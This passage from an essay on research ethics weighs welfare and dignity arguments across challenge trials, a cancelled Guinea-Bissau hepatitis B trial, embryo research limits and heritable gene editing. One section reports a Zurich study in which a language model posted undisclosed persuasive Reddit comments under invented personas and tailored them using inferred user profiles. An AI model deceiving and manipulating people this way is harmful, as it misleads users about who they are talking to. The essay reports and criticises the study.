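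The Belmont commissioners took a middle course on research with a significant risk of serious impairment. They told review committees to insist on a strong justification, usually a likely benefit to the participant or, in rare cases, the "manifest voluntariness" of the participation. The Nuremberg judges had ruled out experiments expected to kill or disable, except perhaps when the doctors running them were also subjects. A utilitarian can defend this exception because researchers who share a risk are less likely to underestimate it. Jonas can defend it because nobody else makes the research so fully their own. Rose had told the judges that he often infected himself with cholera, typhus, malaria and hepatitis, but unlike him, the inmates infected with typhus at Buchenwald had not chosen it.

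## Experiments on which the arguments give different answers

### Volunteers who agree to catch a disease

Like Rose, people who join a human challenge trial choose to be infected. Researchers give them a vaccine or a placebo, expose them to the germ in a clinic, and compare how many fall ill. An ordinary vaccine trial needs thousands of people and must wait until enough of them catch the disease in daily life, but a challenge trial may need only about a hundred people and a few weeks. Doctors have long infected volunteers with influenza, malaria and typhoid, and American regulators licensed a cholera vaccine in 2016 largely because it had worked in a challenge trial. Healthy adults usually recover from these infections, with drugs if necessary.

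Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed the same method for Covid-19 in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* in March 2020, when the disease had no cure. They wanted to enrol only young, healthy adults. Early estimates put the risk of death for infected people in their twenties at about 3 in 10,000, roughly the same as the risk of death from donating a kidney. More than 30,000 people signed up as potential volunteers with 1Day Sooner, a campaign group that kidney donor Josh Morrison co-founded.

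The welfare argument for such a trial is very strong. Suppose that it infects 100 people at that risk, with 0.03 expected deaths, and has a one in ten chance of bringing a vaccine forward by a week, which would save 1,000 lives. The expected gain is 100 lives. But by the same calculation, the trial would still be worth running if each volunteer had a one in ten chance of dying, since the ten expected deaths would be fewer than the 100 lives it would be expected to save. Maximising total welfare therefore puts no fixed limit on risk, and a utilitarian who wants one has to argue for it indirectly.

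In *Limits on risks for healthy volunteers in biomedical research* (2012), David Resnik proposed that healthy volunteers should face no more than a 1% chance of serious harm, partly because a disaster would damage institutions and science as well as the volunteer. In *Limits to research risks* (2009), Franklin Miller and Steven Joffe rejected any limit fixed in advance, but thought the uncertain benefits of any particular study should make researchers cautious about grave risks.

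The British coronavirus trial shows how uncertain both the benefits and the harms of an experiment can be. By the time researchers infected the first volunteers in March 2021, regulators had already authorised several vaccines, so the trial could no longer speed up the first one. It could still teach doctors how the infection develops. Ben Killingley and colleagues reported in 2022 that 18 of the 34 volunteers in their main analysis became infected and none had a serious adverse event, though most of the infected lost some of their sense of smell, a few of them for more than six months. In 2024, William Trender and colleagues found that the infected volunteers had done slightly worse than the others on memory and reasoning tests for up to a year, although none of them had noticed a decline.

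A cautious ceiling leaves a margin for harms that nobody has thought of. It also protects volunteers from researchers who overestimate the value of their own work. These are good reasons, but they support a rule of thumb that should give way if the benefits are large and well established.

It is harder to derive a limit on risk from dignity. The volunteers knew what would happen and could refuse, and the researchers would not have infected them without their consent. Many members of 1Day Sooner campaigned for the trials, so they met Jonas's demand that subjects should will the research as their own purpose. The British volunteers received about £4,500 for their time, which may have influenced some of them. That is a reason to check how the researchers recruited volunteers and whom they paid, but it doesn't affect how much risk a well-off enthusiast may take.

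To those who base dignity on authority over one's own body, a ceiling on the risk volunteers can accept may even seem to violate it. Fahmy's view that consent does not license killing would rule out an experiment that is sure to be fatal, but it sets no numerical limit for experiments that are merely risky. Surgeons remove kidneys from willing donors and towns accept volunteer firefighters, and no one thinks the risk of death makes either practice a violation of dignity.

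Defenders of authority over the body can still support limits on what researchers do. A volunteer's consent removes her own complaint, but it doesn't oblige anyone to infect her, and a doctor may decline because he does not want to kill a healthy woman. His refusal rests on a concern about his own conduct rather than on her dignity. Consent also covers only the people who give it. In 2017, an American ethics panel advised against infecting volunteers with Zika for the time being, partly because they might pass the virus to sexual partners or to a fetus. Quarantine can reduce this kind of risk, and both sides have reason to require it.

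Utilitarianism can also be the stricter of the two arguments. Suppose a man offers to run a 1% risk of death in a study that would settle a trivial question. A utilitarian would forbid it as a waste, while someone who cares only about the man's authority over his own body would have no objection. Most of the support for a rule against dangerous experiments comes from concern for welfare, even though the rule looks like a protection of dignity.

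### Newborns in Guinea-Bissau

A trial planned for Guinea-Bissau would have enrolled newborns, who could not volunteer, and the danger to them came from not receiving a vaccine. Hepatitis B is a virus that damages the liver and can pass from an infected mother to her child during birth. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends a first dose of vaccine within 24 hours of birth. Guinea-Bissau gives the first dose at six weeks, too late to stop infection at birth, and planned to add the earlier dose by 2028.

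Researchers at the Bandim Health Project, a Danish–Guinean research centre that has worked in the country since 1978, saw this delay as an opportunity. Their trial, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) agreed in December 2025 to support with $1.6 million, would have involved about 14,000 newborns. Under the January version of Bandim Health Project's *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026), all the babies would get the usual birth vaccines against tuberculosis and polio, and half, chosen at random, would also get the hepatitis B dose. The investigators accepted that the dose prevents hepatitis B and wanted to know whether it had other effects, good or bad. They planned to count how many babies died or went into hospital with an infection in the first six weeks.

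They defended the trial by arguing that no child would get less than under national policy. In Bandim Health Project's *Response to WHO Statement* (2026), they added that the trial would reduce the number of babies exposed to infection, since without it none would get the birth dose. According to Scientific American, the US health department defended the design in the same way.

WHO had published its objections the day before, on 13 February, in its *Statement on the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccine Trial in Guinea-Bissau*. It called withholding the dose unethical because the vaccine prevents 70–95% of transmission from mother to child, and a baby without it risks chronic infection, cirrhosis and liver cancer. It added that "exploiting scarcity is not ethical". WHO also found no credible sign of the side effects the investigators wanted to look for, and thought that a trial without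 a placebo would give biased results.

By then the government had stopped the trial. Cullinan's *'Suspended or Cancelled'* (2026) reported that the health minister, Quinhin Nantote, described it as both suspended and cancelled on 22 January. The foreign minister later told Reuters that it was "not going to happen, period", according to CIDRAP's *Guinea-Bissau officials stop CDC-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial*. The investigators still revised their plans. The August version of Bandim Health Project's *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026) adds a placebo and calls for mothers to be tested for hepatitis B and HIV. The national ethics committee approved the changes in July, and a dean at the University of Southern Denmark gave formal approval on 7 October.

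Six days later, Nantote said that his ministry had not authorised the trial. According to EconoTimes' *Researcher Says Guinea-Bissau Newborn Hepatitis B Trial Will Not Proceed* (2026), police searched the centre on 19 October and seized hepatitis B vaccines. The lead researcher, Frederik Schaltz-Buchholzer, then announced that the trial would not go ahead because it lacked government approval. Dominican Republic Post's *Why Guinea-Bissau halted a controversial hepatitis vaccine trial for babies* (2026) quotes one of the researchers calling the cancellation a "significant setback" for African science. WHO's representative in the country told the BBC that officials were considering introducing the birth dose early in 2027 (reprinted in Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau*, 2026).

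### Better off than what?

Both sides can claim that welfare supports them because they compare the trial with different alternatives. An earlier Bandim survey found that about 15% of women in the capital carried the virus, and a review the investigators cite found that the birth dose cuts mother-to-child transmission by 72%. The table gives the expected infections at birth among 14,500 babies, assuming that one infected mother in ten would pass on the virus without the dose.

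| What happens | Infections at birth |
|---|---|
| No trial, and no birth dose before 2028 | About 220 |
| The original trial, with the dose for half the babies | About 140 |
| A test for every mother, with the dose for exposed babies | About 60 |
| The dose for every baby | About 60 |

The investigators are right that the original trial beats the first row, and WHO is right that it is much worse than the last. A utilitarian has to ask what the researchers could have done instead, and the third row is a problem for the investigators because they could test every mother, vaccinate the exposed babies, and still randomise all the others to learn whether the vaccine has other effects. The January protocol already promised immediate vaccination if a mother was a known carrier, but few carriers know they are infected.

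In Bandim Health Project's *A Statement on Ethical Questions Raised*, the investigators explained leaving out the test by asking what they would owe to mothers who tested positive in a country without established treatment programmes, and to those mothers' older children. These are real difficulties, but it seems odd to protect a mother from upsetting news by leaving her baby unprotected against the infection. Bandim Health Project's *Hepatitis B Birth-Dose Trial in Guinea-Bissau* (2026) also mentions the effect on recruitment and statistical power, a reason that serves the study rather than the babies. David Boulware, who designs clinical trials at the University of Minnesota, criticised the January version of the protocol in Inside Medicine's *A newly revised protocol of the CDC-funded Hepatitis B vaccine trial*, calling foreseeable harm to the babies of undiagnosed carriers the core unresolved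 issue.

Under the welfare argument, what other countries might learn also counts. Under the same assumptions, the birth dose prevents about 11 infections per 1,000 babies. Around 90% of babies infected at birth become chronic carriers, and up to a quarter of carriers die of the disease, so the dose saves perhaps 2.4 lives per 1,000, mostly decades later. The investigators expected 1.4% of the babies to die within six weeks. If the dose raised that figure by a quarter, it would cause 3.5 deaths per 1,000, more than it prevents. If ten million African babies a year were due to receive it, discovering this and withholding the dose would save about 11,000 lives a year.

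But a trial with the usual statistical threshold has about a 2.5% chance of wrongly indicating harm where there is none, and if countries then dropped the dose, about 24,000 lives a year would be lost. Since the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a real increase of that size, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss only if the chance that the dose is this harmful is above roughly 6 or 7%. WHO would put the chance far lower. The investigators would presumably put it higher because of their earlier work on vaccines, but Danish critics have accused the group of playing down results that don't fit its theory.

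The calculation leaves out the 7,250 babies who would not have had the dose. They might have suffered about 80 preventable infections and up to 18 deaths, which would barely change a total in the tens of thousands. A utilitarian who thought real harm likely enough, and had no better design available, would have to approve the original trial. Someone who believes in dignity ought to object to it whatever the numbers.

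### The best proven treatment

Some doctors thought they had already settled this question in the Declaration of Helsinki, which requires researchers to test a new treatment against the "best proven intervention". Researchers may use a placebo or no treatment if no proven intervention exists, or if they have compelling scientific reasons and the participants who go without the best proven intervention face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. The clause does not mention what a participant could otherwise afford. Chronic hepatitis B is serious and usually irreversible, so on a plain reading the January protocol does not meet this condition.

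The Bandim investigators reply, correctly, that people have debated the clause for decades. In 1994, an American and French trial showed that the drug zidovudine could cut the transmission of HIV from mother to child from about 25% to 8%. The treatment cost around $800, began months before birth and included an infusion during labour, so poor countries could not provide it. Researchers therefore tested shorter and cheaper courses in those countries, and most of these trials gave the control group a placebo.

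Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe attacked these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. They counted sixteen in developing countries, fifteen of which left some women without an effective drug, and argued that researchers could have compared the short course with the longer one. In the same issue, the journal's editor, Marcia Angell, compared the trials to Tuskegee. Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who headed the US National Institutes of Health and the CDC, replied that health ministries needed to know whether the short course was better than no treatment, which was what their patients were getting. In 1998, a trial in Thailand showed that a short course halved transmission compared with a placebo, and sponsors soon stopped using placebos in similar trials.

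The HIV researchers had a better excuse than the Bandim investigators. A ministry could not use the full zidovudine course, and it was unclear whether the short one worked. In Guinea-Bissau, the best proven intervention was the vaccine under study, which costs less than a dollar a dose and which the country had already decided to adopt. The Bandim investigators answer that some children in their trial would get more than the national standard and none would get less, but this was also true of the HIV trials, in which half the women received a drug they would not otherwise have had.

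The investigators also appealed to clinical equipoise, which the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman introduced in 1987. A doctor seems to betray her patient if she has his treatment assigned at random when she prefers one of the options. Freedman answered that she may enrol him if experts really disagree about which arm of the trial is better, because her own preference is then no more reliable than a colleague's. The idea lets researchers run useful trials without sacrificing any participant, and both sides of the dispute about dignity can accept it.

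In the Bandim trial, any equipoise depended on whether the mother carried the virus. The investigators wrote that the birth dose has no tangible benefit for babies of uninfected mothers, so experts might disagree about giving it to those babies if its side effects are unknown. Hardly any expert would advise withholding it from babies of infected mothers. Because the January protocol mixed the two groups, there was uncertainty on average, but not about the babies most at risk. A finger-prick test of the mothers could have separated the groups.

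The statement on ethical questions has another argument for equipoise. Some critics accused the investigators of depriving babies of a vital vaccine, others accused them of exposing babies to a harmful one, and the two accusations could not both be correct. But a vaccine can be vital for one baby and slightly harmful to another, and in any case, a quarrel among members of the public is not disagreement among experts.

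### Exploitation without loss

Africa's public health agency, the Africa CDC, objected that the trial exploited the vaccine shortage to find participants, according to BMJ Group's *Controversial African vaccine trial likened to Tuskegee is “cancelled”*. Magda Robalo, a former health minister of Guinea-Bissau, objected on grounds of status. In IBTimes UK's *'We Are Not Guinea Pigs'*, she says "We demand respect" and that her people are "not a population to be used" for what researchers cannot do in richer countries.

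It is hard to explain how researchers can wrong people they leave better off. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer studied the problem in *Exploitation* (1996). Suppose that a tug captain finds a sinking yacht and demands the owner's house in return for a tow. The owner agrees and is better off, yet the captain has clearly taken advantage of him. But it seems strange to condemn this captain more severely than one who sails past without helping. Likewise, few people accuse universities that never did research in Guinea-Bissau of wronging newborns there.

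A defender of dignity can answer that contact with people creates duties towards them. The second captain may also have had a duty to rescue the yacht, but the first captain, once alongside, owes its owner a fair price. Researchers who enrol a baby, expect to learn from her and have the vaccine in the refrigerator owe her more than they owe a stranger. This explains why "no less than national policy" seems a poor defence. The researchers are asking what they may withhold, and national policy only describes what the state fails to provide.

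The ban on mere use supports this answer less well. The mothers would have given written consent, and a mother who understood the trial might sensibly have agreed, since it offered her baby an even chance of a vaccine she could not otherwise get. The men at Tuskegee never had that choice. The distinction between doing harm and allowing it doesn't support the answer either, because the virus, not the researchers, would have infected the babies.

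The revised protocol allows a rough test of which objection mattered. If the investigators kept the rule about known carriers, testing the mothers would have removed most of the foreseeable harm. Babies in the control group would have had about the same vaccines at birth as those in most European countries, which give the birth dose only when the mother carries the virus. Some risk would have remained, because small children in Guinea-Bissau are more likely to catch the virus from people around them. But the investigators could reasonably have said that a European committee would allow everything they were asking of these families.

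The government still said no, perhaps because officials cared about more than harm, because they no longer trusted this research group, or because they were angry to learn from the press that a trial they had suspended was about to begin. Robalo also demands respect on behalf of a country, which can conflict with respect for a mother who wants her baby to take part. Etinson's view that dignity concerns humiliation may fit Robalo's complaint better than a view based on individual consent. Robalo objects to a ranking in which some populations are suitable for experiments and others are not, and a signed consent form does not remove that ranking.

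Most of WHO's objections are about harm to the babies and the poor quality of the evidence, while Robalo's are about standing. Someone could accept either kind of objection and reject the other. Widespread opposition to the trial therefore supports a dignity-based constraint no more than it supports a well-applied principle of welfare.

### Arguing with strangers who were not there

The harm in the third case was so small that it is hard to identify in terms of welfare. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to change their minds, and award a mark called a delta to anyone who succeeds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used a language model to write more than 1,700 comments, which they posted there. They did not tell the users, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The model's personas included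 a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts, so that the first could tailor its argument.

The researchers reported in a draft paper that the comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of comments written by people. They told the moderators about the experiment in March. The moderators informed the users on 26 April and filed a complaint.

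The researchers defended the study on grounds of welfare, arguing that society needs to know how well such systems persuade because people with worse motives will use them. They said that asking for consent would have spoiled the result. They had read each comment before posting it, to keep out anything harmful. They apologised for the disruption but said the benefits outweighed the risks. The university at first took a similar view. It formally warned the principal investigator but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate.

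Public anger changed this. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and threatened legal action. The university then announced that the researchers had decided not to publish, and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. It also said the committee had advised the team before the experiment to inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding.

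It is hard to say who suffered in the Zurich experiment. A user who changed her mind because of a rape victim's story had received false evidence, which is a small harm. Most of the distress began in April, when the users found out about the deception. On a strict accounting of welfare, the announcement would therefore be worse than the deception, and the researchers should have kept quiet. The disclosure of the Tuskegee study raises the same difficulty, but the men in that study had also lost years of life, whereas almost all the harm at Zurich was the distress of finding out.

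A rule utilitarian has a better argument. If every laboratory could run such a study whenever it judged the benefits sufficient, nobody on the forum could assume that a stranger's story was true, and the forum would no longer serve its purpose. The researchers' findings make this worse, since readers would have to suspect the most persuasive comments. This supports a firm rule against undisclosed experiments of this kind. But on this argument, the Zurich study was wrong because it was an instance of a harmful practice, not because of what it did to anyone in particular.

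The dignity argument starts with the users. They could not refuse, because they did not know there was anything to refuse, and they had come to reason with other people. Someone who patiently explains herself to a stranger treats him as a person who can answer for what he says. Here there was no such person, and the researchers recorded her reply as data. They evidently knew that consent mattered, because they told the model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

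But a rule against all research without consent would condemn too much. Economists have sent employers thousands of invented job applications, identical except for the applicant's name, to measure racial discrimination. The employers did not agree to this and wasted some time on applicants who did not exist, yet most people think the studies are justified. What the deceived people were entitled to can explain why these studies differ from the forum experiment. An employer who advertises a job has to treat applicants fairly and can hardly object when someone checks. The forum's users were accountable to nobody for their private opinions, and a forum rule entitled them to expect that they were talking with humans. As Fahmy argued about mere use in general, we have to know what people owe each other before we can tell whether a use of them is wrong.

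The researchers also had alternatives. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on arguments from the same forum by collecting old posts and paying people to compare the replies. That method measures persuasion in a less natural setting, but it deceives nobody. Researchers could also ask a forum's members whether they would accept some unlabelled AI comments over the coming months, and then identify those comments at the end. Members who agreed would be a little more suspicious than usual, so the results would be a little less accurate. A utilitarian has to decide whether that loss of accuracy matters more than the members' permission, while someone who bases the need for consent on the members' authority thinks the researchers should accept the loss.

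That authority need not be absolute. Sen's Donna may break into a room to save Ali from a beating, and a researcher might be justified in deceiving a forum if that were the only way to stop a campaign of incitement to murder. The Zurich team faced no such emergency. On the dignity-based view, the team slightly wronged each person as soon as she replied to one of its invented characters. On the utilitarian's view, a user who left the forum in March and never heard about the experiment has little or nothing to complain about.

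## Embryos, gene editing and the charge that dignity adds nothing

A critic of the Zurich experiment can say that the researchers should have asked the forum's users, without mentioning dignity. The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin thinks the concept is similarly unnecessary throughout medical ethics. In "Dignity Is a Useless Concept", a 2003 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, she argued that appeals to dignity are either vague restatements of more precise ideas or mere slogans. She wrote that people use the word to mean respect for persons or for their autonomy.

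Macklin takes a third position. Utilitarians and deontologists argue about where dignity-based constraints come from, but she thinks the only constraints are those based on people's choices and interests, which either side may then try to justify. The surgeon's dilemma can't show whether she is right, because the young man has refused, and his refusal explains the objection as well as his dignity does. Research on human embryos is a better test, since nobody refuses and no existing person is harmed.

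### Macklin and Pinker

Macklin removed the word "dignity" from arguments that used it to see whether anything was lost. Codes of research ethics that mention dignity also require consent, confidentiality and freedom from discrimination, and those requirements make sense without it. People who ask to die with dignity want to refuse treatment that would only prolong their dying. Her hardest case was medical students practising procedures on patients who have just died. A corpse has no autonomy to respect, but she thought the objection came down to how the relatives would feel. She also complained that the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, had condemned cloning as a threat to dignity without giving a criterion for when something violates it.

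The council responded with a volume of 28 essays and commentaries, which the psychologist Steven Pinker attacked in *The Stupidity of Dignity* (2008), published in The New Republic. He argued that standards of dignity vary with time and place, and that people willingly trade dignity for other goods, as when they agree to a colonoscopy. He added that appeals to dignity can do harm, since despots and religious censors have often claimed to be defending the dignity of a state or a creed. In his view, the principle of autonomy is enough to explain why what the Nazi doctors and the Tuskegee researchers did was wrong, and dignity adds only a way for third parties to object to what people freely choose for themselves.

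The first two of these points are about composure. A patient who agrees to a colonoscopy gives up some composure, but she keeps the status that forbids the doctor to examine her without her consent. *Steven Pinker's Stupid Tantrum*, in First Things, objects that Pinker confuses intrinsic worth with the avoidance of embarrassment. A second reply in the magazine, *The Very Autonomous Steven Pinker*, concedes much of what he says about dignity being relative and open to trade, though.

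Pinker has a better argument about the harm of delay. If bans and red tape delayed biomedical progress by only ten years, he wrote, millions of people with failing organs and degenerative diseases would suffer and die needlessly. Jonas was thinking of experiments on people when he called such progress optional. Anyone who wants to slow other kinds of research has to explain whom that research wrongs.

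### Patients who say they lost their dignity

Schroeder (2008), in *Dignity: Two Riddles and Four Concepts*, answers Macklin by separating four concepts of dignity. Opponents of assisted suicide usually mean a worth that nobody can lose, while campaigners for a dignified death mean composure or virtue, which pain and incontinence can undermine. Both sides can therefore use the word without making it meaningless. But Macklin can still ask what any of the four concepts adds to medical ethics.

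Killmister (2010), in *Dignity: not such a useless concept*, answers the charge by defining dignity as the inherent capacity to uphold one's principles, which is distinct from the present ability to exercise it. Suppose nurses leave a woman half-naked on a trolley in a crowded corridor. She agreed to come into hospital, and nobody has overruled her decisions. She complains that they made her abandon standards of privacy she has always kept. Killmister concludes that respecting autonomy means respecting a person's self-government, whereas respecting dignity means respecting her self-worth. Macklin could reply that "respect for persons" covers this too. But if that phrase covers every way of acknowledging someone's standing, it is a synonym for "dignity", and Macklin's objection is only about words. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the responses to Macklin's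 editorial, adds that people also use "autonomy" vaguely and as a slogan.

In *A case for dignity* (2018), the philosopher Linda Barclay describes people whose treatment seems wrong although it neither harms them nor overrides their wishes. Mary has advanced dementia and hates wearing clothes, so her carers let her walk around the nursing home in a nappy. Steve, who has profound cognitive and physical disabilities, loves to feed himself but makes a mess, so his family puts his food on newspaper on the floor. Both are happy and kindly looked after. Barclay thinks the trouble is that nobody treats them as social equals, which is what she takes dignity to be.

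Barclay's defence of dignity concedes a great deal. BioEdge's *‘Human dignity’ is not ‘useless’* reports that she agrees with Macklin that the idea of intrinsic dignity is useless. She also accepts that it may be right to leave Mary undressed if clothes cause her real anguish. That makes dignity one good among several, and a utilitarian could count it if willing to count a loss of standing that Mary doesn't notice.

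Cases involving consent are harder for Macklin. According to *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct*, if respecting dignity were only respecting autonomy, voluntary slavery would not infringe it. *The Dignity of Human Life* holds that it would be an indignity for surgeons to practise amputations on people's living but unconscious bodies, even if those people had volunteered. Someone who bases dignity on authority over one's own body can perhaps explain why voluntary slavery infringes it, since the slave gives up the very authority he is exercising. It is less clear how she could explain the indignity of the amputations.

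### Embryos and the 14-day limit

All of these cases involve a person whom others humiliate, rank or use. An embryo in a dish has no standards to abandon and no wishes to override, but in 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock concluded that embryos deserved some legal protection, though not the status of a child or an adult. It proposed prohibiting researchers from growing human embryos for more than 14 days. At about that age the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis, appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. British law has imposed this limit since 1990, and many other countries have adopted it.

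For decades the limit did not restrict scientists in practice, because nobody could keep embryos alive in a laboratory for more than about seven days (Greely, 2022, *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*). Several groups have since reached 12 or 13 days. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British body, recommended a new limit of 30 days. Researchers could then study how organs begin to form and how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes. The council hopes this research will lead to more successful IVF, fewer miscarriages and a better understanding of developmental conditions. Any project that went beyond 14 days would have to justify its own time limit, which the regulator would enforce.

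The welfare argument for the change is strong. An embryo of 30 days has no working brain, so its life cannot go well or badly for it. Usually the donors have agreed, and the clinic would otherwise discard the embryo. The main harms are the distress of people who object and perhaps some loss of trust in science, and a clear legal limit reduces both. A utilitarian who counts the welfare of possible people may object that the embryo could have become a happy person, but nobody intends to transfer a spare embryo to a womb, and the same objection would count against contraception.

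On this view, the benefits determine where the limit should be. Greely's own proposal depends mainly on when laboratory embryos are crucial to research. He puts this at the first four or five weeks, when miscarried or aborted embryos are very hard to obtain. This is sensible, but the limit would move if scientists needed older embryos. A limit based on the embryo's dignity should depend on facts about the embryo.

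LifeNews' *UK Scientists Want to Kill Unborn Babies With Beating Hearts* (2026) quotes the campaign group Right to Life UK, which objects to the plan as "extreme and inhumane". On this group's view, the heartbeat, which starts at about three weeks, can't be what matters, because anyone who thinks an embryo has the dignity of a person must object to destroying it on the first day. The existing rule does little for someone with that view. It allows researchers to destroy an embryo on day 13 and forbids them to keep it alive on day 15. A rule that required experimenters to kill prisoners within a fortnight would not protect the prisoners either.

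The limit makes more sense as restraint towards something of human origin. People would be appalled if medical students played catch with a cadaver's hand, though few of them think the cadaver has rights.

A Kantian would struggle to give the embryo more than this. The Formula of Humanity protects only rational nature, so a researcher who uses an embryo merely as a means does not wrong it. According to Schaber (2013), in *Human Rights and Human Dignity*, Schroeder later concluded that Kant's idea of dignity cannot justify rights that all humans have.

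Some Kantians reply that an embryo is potentially a person. Allen Wood has argued that anyone who honours rational nature should also respect beings that have it only potentially or once had it. Killmister's distinction between capacity and ability also seems to help, since she says an infant has the capacity for language before it has the ability. But she concedes that her account excludes anyone who never has been and never will be self-conscious, and an embryo that researchers destroy at 30 days will never be self-conscious. Ryan points out that her account also excludes infants such as Charlie Gard. In any case, potential is weak support for a veto. A medical student's potential to become a doctor is a reason to teach her, but it doesn't yet entitle her to prescribe drugs.

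Embryo models make potential still harder to rely on. Scientists assemble them from stem cells, without an egg or sperm, and the most complete ones resemble embryos about two weeks old. In 2025 the International Society for Stem Cell Research told scientists not to transfer them to a womb or grow them to viability. The rules are still developing. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) describes an ethical framework that Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed, and *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers what the next update of French bioethics law might change.

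Suppose an embryo model could develop into a baby. The baby would have the same dignity as any other, so dignity cannot require fertilisation. But the model might have begun as skin cells that a technician turned into stem cells, and someone who bases dignity on potential would have to say when in the procedure the cells acquired dignity.

### The Oviedo Convention and heritable gene editing

The main treaty on dignity in biology and medicine is the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, which about thirty countries have ratified. It requires states to protect the dignity of "all human beings" and the rights of "everyone", but its drafters could not agree on whether these words cover embryos, so they left national law to decide whom they cover. Article 18 requires adequate protection for embryos wherever the law allows research on them, and prohibits creating embryos for research.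 A utilitarian will find this prohibition puzzling, because an embryo created for research loses no more than one left over from fertility treatment. The prohibition makes sense only if one can wrong an embryo by creating it purely as a tool, which extends the ban on merely using persons to something that is not yet a person. Britain allows researchers to create embryos and has never signed the Convention. Germany has not signed it either, and critics there thought it gave too little protection to people who cannot consent.

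Article 13 lets doctors modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. Cancer treatment that happens to alter a man's sperm is therefore lawful, but an edit meant to prevent disease in his grandchildren is not.

The only known attempt to produce gene-edited children is easy to condemn without mentioning dignity. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Doctors already had safe ways to stop the father passing on the virus, the edits were imprecise, and the consent form described the project as vaccine research. A court sent him to prison. In May 2025, three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Later that year, at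 least two American companies said they were working towards heritable editing.

Even if editing were safe, most couples would not need it, because doctors can test embryos and transfer a healthy one. When both parents carry one copy of the gene for a recessive disease, each embryo has a one in four chance of inheriting the disease. If a couple has five embryos, the chance that all of them have it is about one in a thousand. Editing would matter mainly to couples whose embryos all have the disease, for example because both parents have sickle cell disease.

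If doctors could one day correct the gene in such an embryo as safely as they now carry out IVF, the child would escape a painful illness and the chemotherapy required by the gene therapy approved for patients in 2023. Since any mistake could pass to the child's descendants, a utilitarian should demand stronger evidence than for an ordinary treatment, but would approve the edit once that evidence existed. Article 13 would still forbid it. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee reviewed the article and concluded in 2022 that the conditions for changing it had not been met.

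It is hard to say whom the doctors would wrong. The child cannot consent, but nobody consents to the genes they are born with. Kant wrote that parents bring a person into the world without her consent, and so have a duty to her to make her content with her condition as far as they can. That duty is, if anything, a reason to make the correction.

Jürgen Habermas made a careful attempt to identify a victim in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). He distinguished human dignity in the strict sense, which belongs to persons who can make demands of one another, from a wider dignity of human life that embryos share. His main argument against editing concerns the later person. A child whose parents chose her traits may not be able to see herself as the sole author of her life, since she can contest her upbringing but not her genome. One can reply that a child does not choose her genes when they are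 left to chance either. Habermas also accepted edits to which the child would presumably agree, such as those that prevent grave disease. His argument therefore counts against designing a child's talents but not against correcting the sickle cell gene.

A ban without exceptions seems to require an appeal to the dignity of humanity as a whole. The Convention's preamble calls for respect for the human being both as an individual and as a member of the species. UNESCO's 1997 declaration describes the human genome as, in a symbolic sense, the heritage of humanity. The declaration is not legally binding, as Malby (2013) notes, unlike the protocol against human cloning that the Council of Europe added to the Convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a theory of humanity's dignity by George Kateb, who thinks that individuals have equal status and that humanity has a stature beyond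 comparison with other species. He does not believe that the species exists over and above its members, but thinks people are so interdependent that for some purposes we can treat the species as one agent.

This doesn't give the ban much support. A species cannot refuse anything or hold anyone to account, so the doctors still wrong nobody. The genome is not a fixed inheritance either, since every child is born with dozens of new mutations. And Kateb bases humanity's stature partly on its capacity to create itself, and gene editing might be said to exercise that capacity.

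The drafters also worried, more persuasively, that people would use the technique to produce whole groups with chosen characteristics. This is close to Robalo's complaint about a ranking of populations. It concerns how persons stand towards one another, and one can share it without attributing dignity to a species. But it supports strict rules about enhancement more than it supports leaving a child to live with sickle cell disease.

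### Who has dignity

If an embryo has dignity, something must give it that dignity. The table applies the usual candidates.

| What dignity rests on | Newborn | Embryo at 20 days | Embryo model at 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agency | No | No | No |
| Potential for rational agency | Usually | Yes, if being in a dish doesn't matter | Unknown |
| Capacity to feel | Yes | No | No |
| Membership of the human species | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
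| Creation in God's image | Yes | Yes, in Catholic teaching | Unclear |
| A status that society confers | Yes | Only if society confers it | Only if society confers it |

Kant's argument relies on the first row, and utilitarians count only beings that can feel, or at least have interests, so neither gives the embryo a dignity of its own. Deontologists and utilitarians therefore don't divide over embryos as they do over the surgeon. Deontologists who agree about what dignity forbids can still disagree about embryo research because they disagree about who has dignity. One who thinks an embryo is a person will forbid the research however many miscarriages it would prevent, while one who bases constraints on rational agency can approve the same experiments a utilitarian would.

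Species membership is probably the best basis for dignity for anyone who wants to include embryos. Walters argues from the way people love one another. *The Dignity of Human Life* argues from the equal basic worth of human beings, which it takes to require valuing a person's very existence. Both have to explain why being human matters apart from what humans can do or feel.

Whom we would rescue first doesn't settle whom we may kill. Rescuers may leave Foot's lone swimmer to drown while they save five others, but this doesn't show that they may kill him to save the five. The same distinction applies when critics say, as they often do, that nobody believes a frozen embryo is the equal of a newborn, since anyone would carry one baby out of a burning clinic before a freezer containing a thousand embryos. They are right, but this doesn't show that embryos may be destroyed for the benefit of others.

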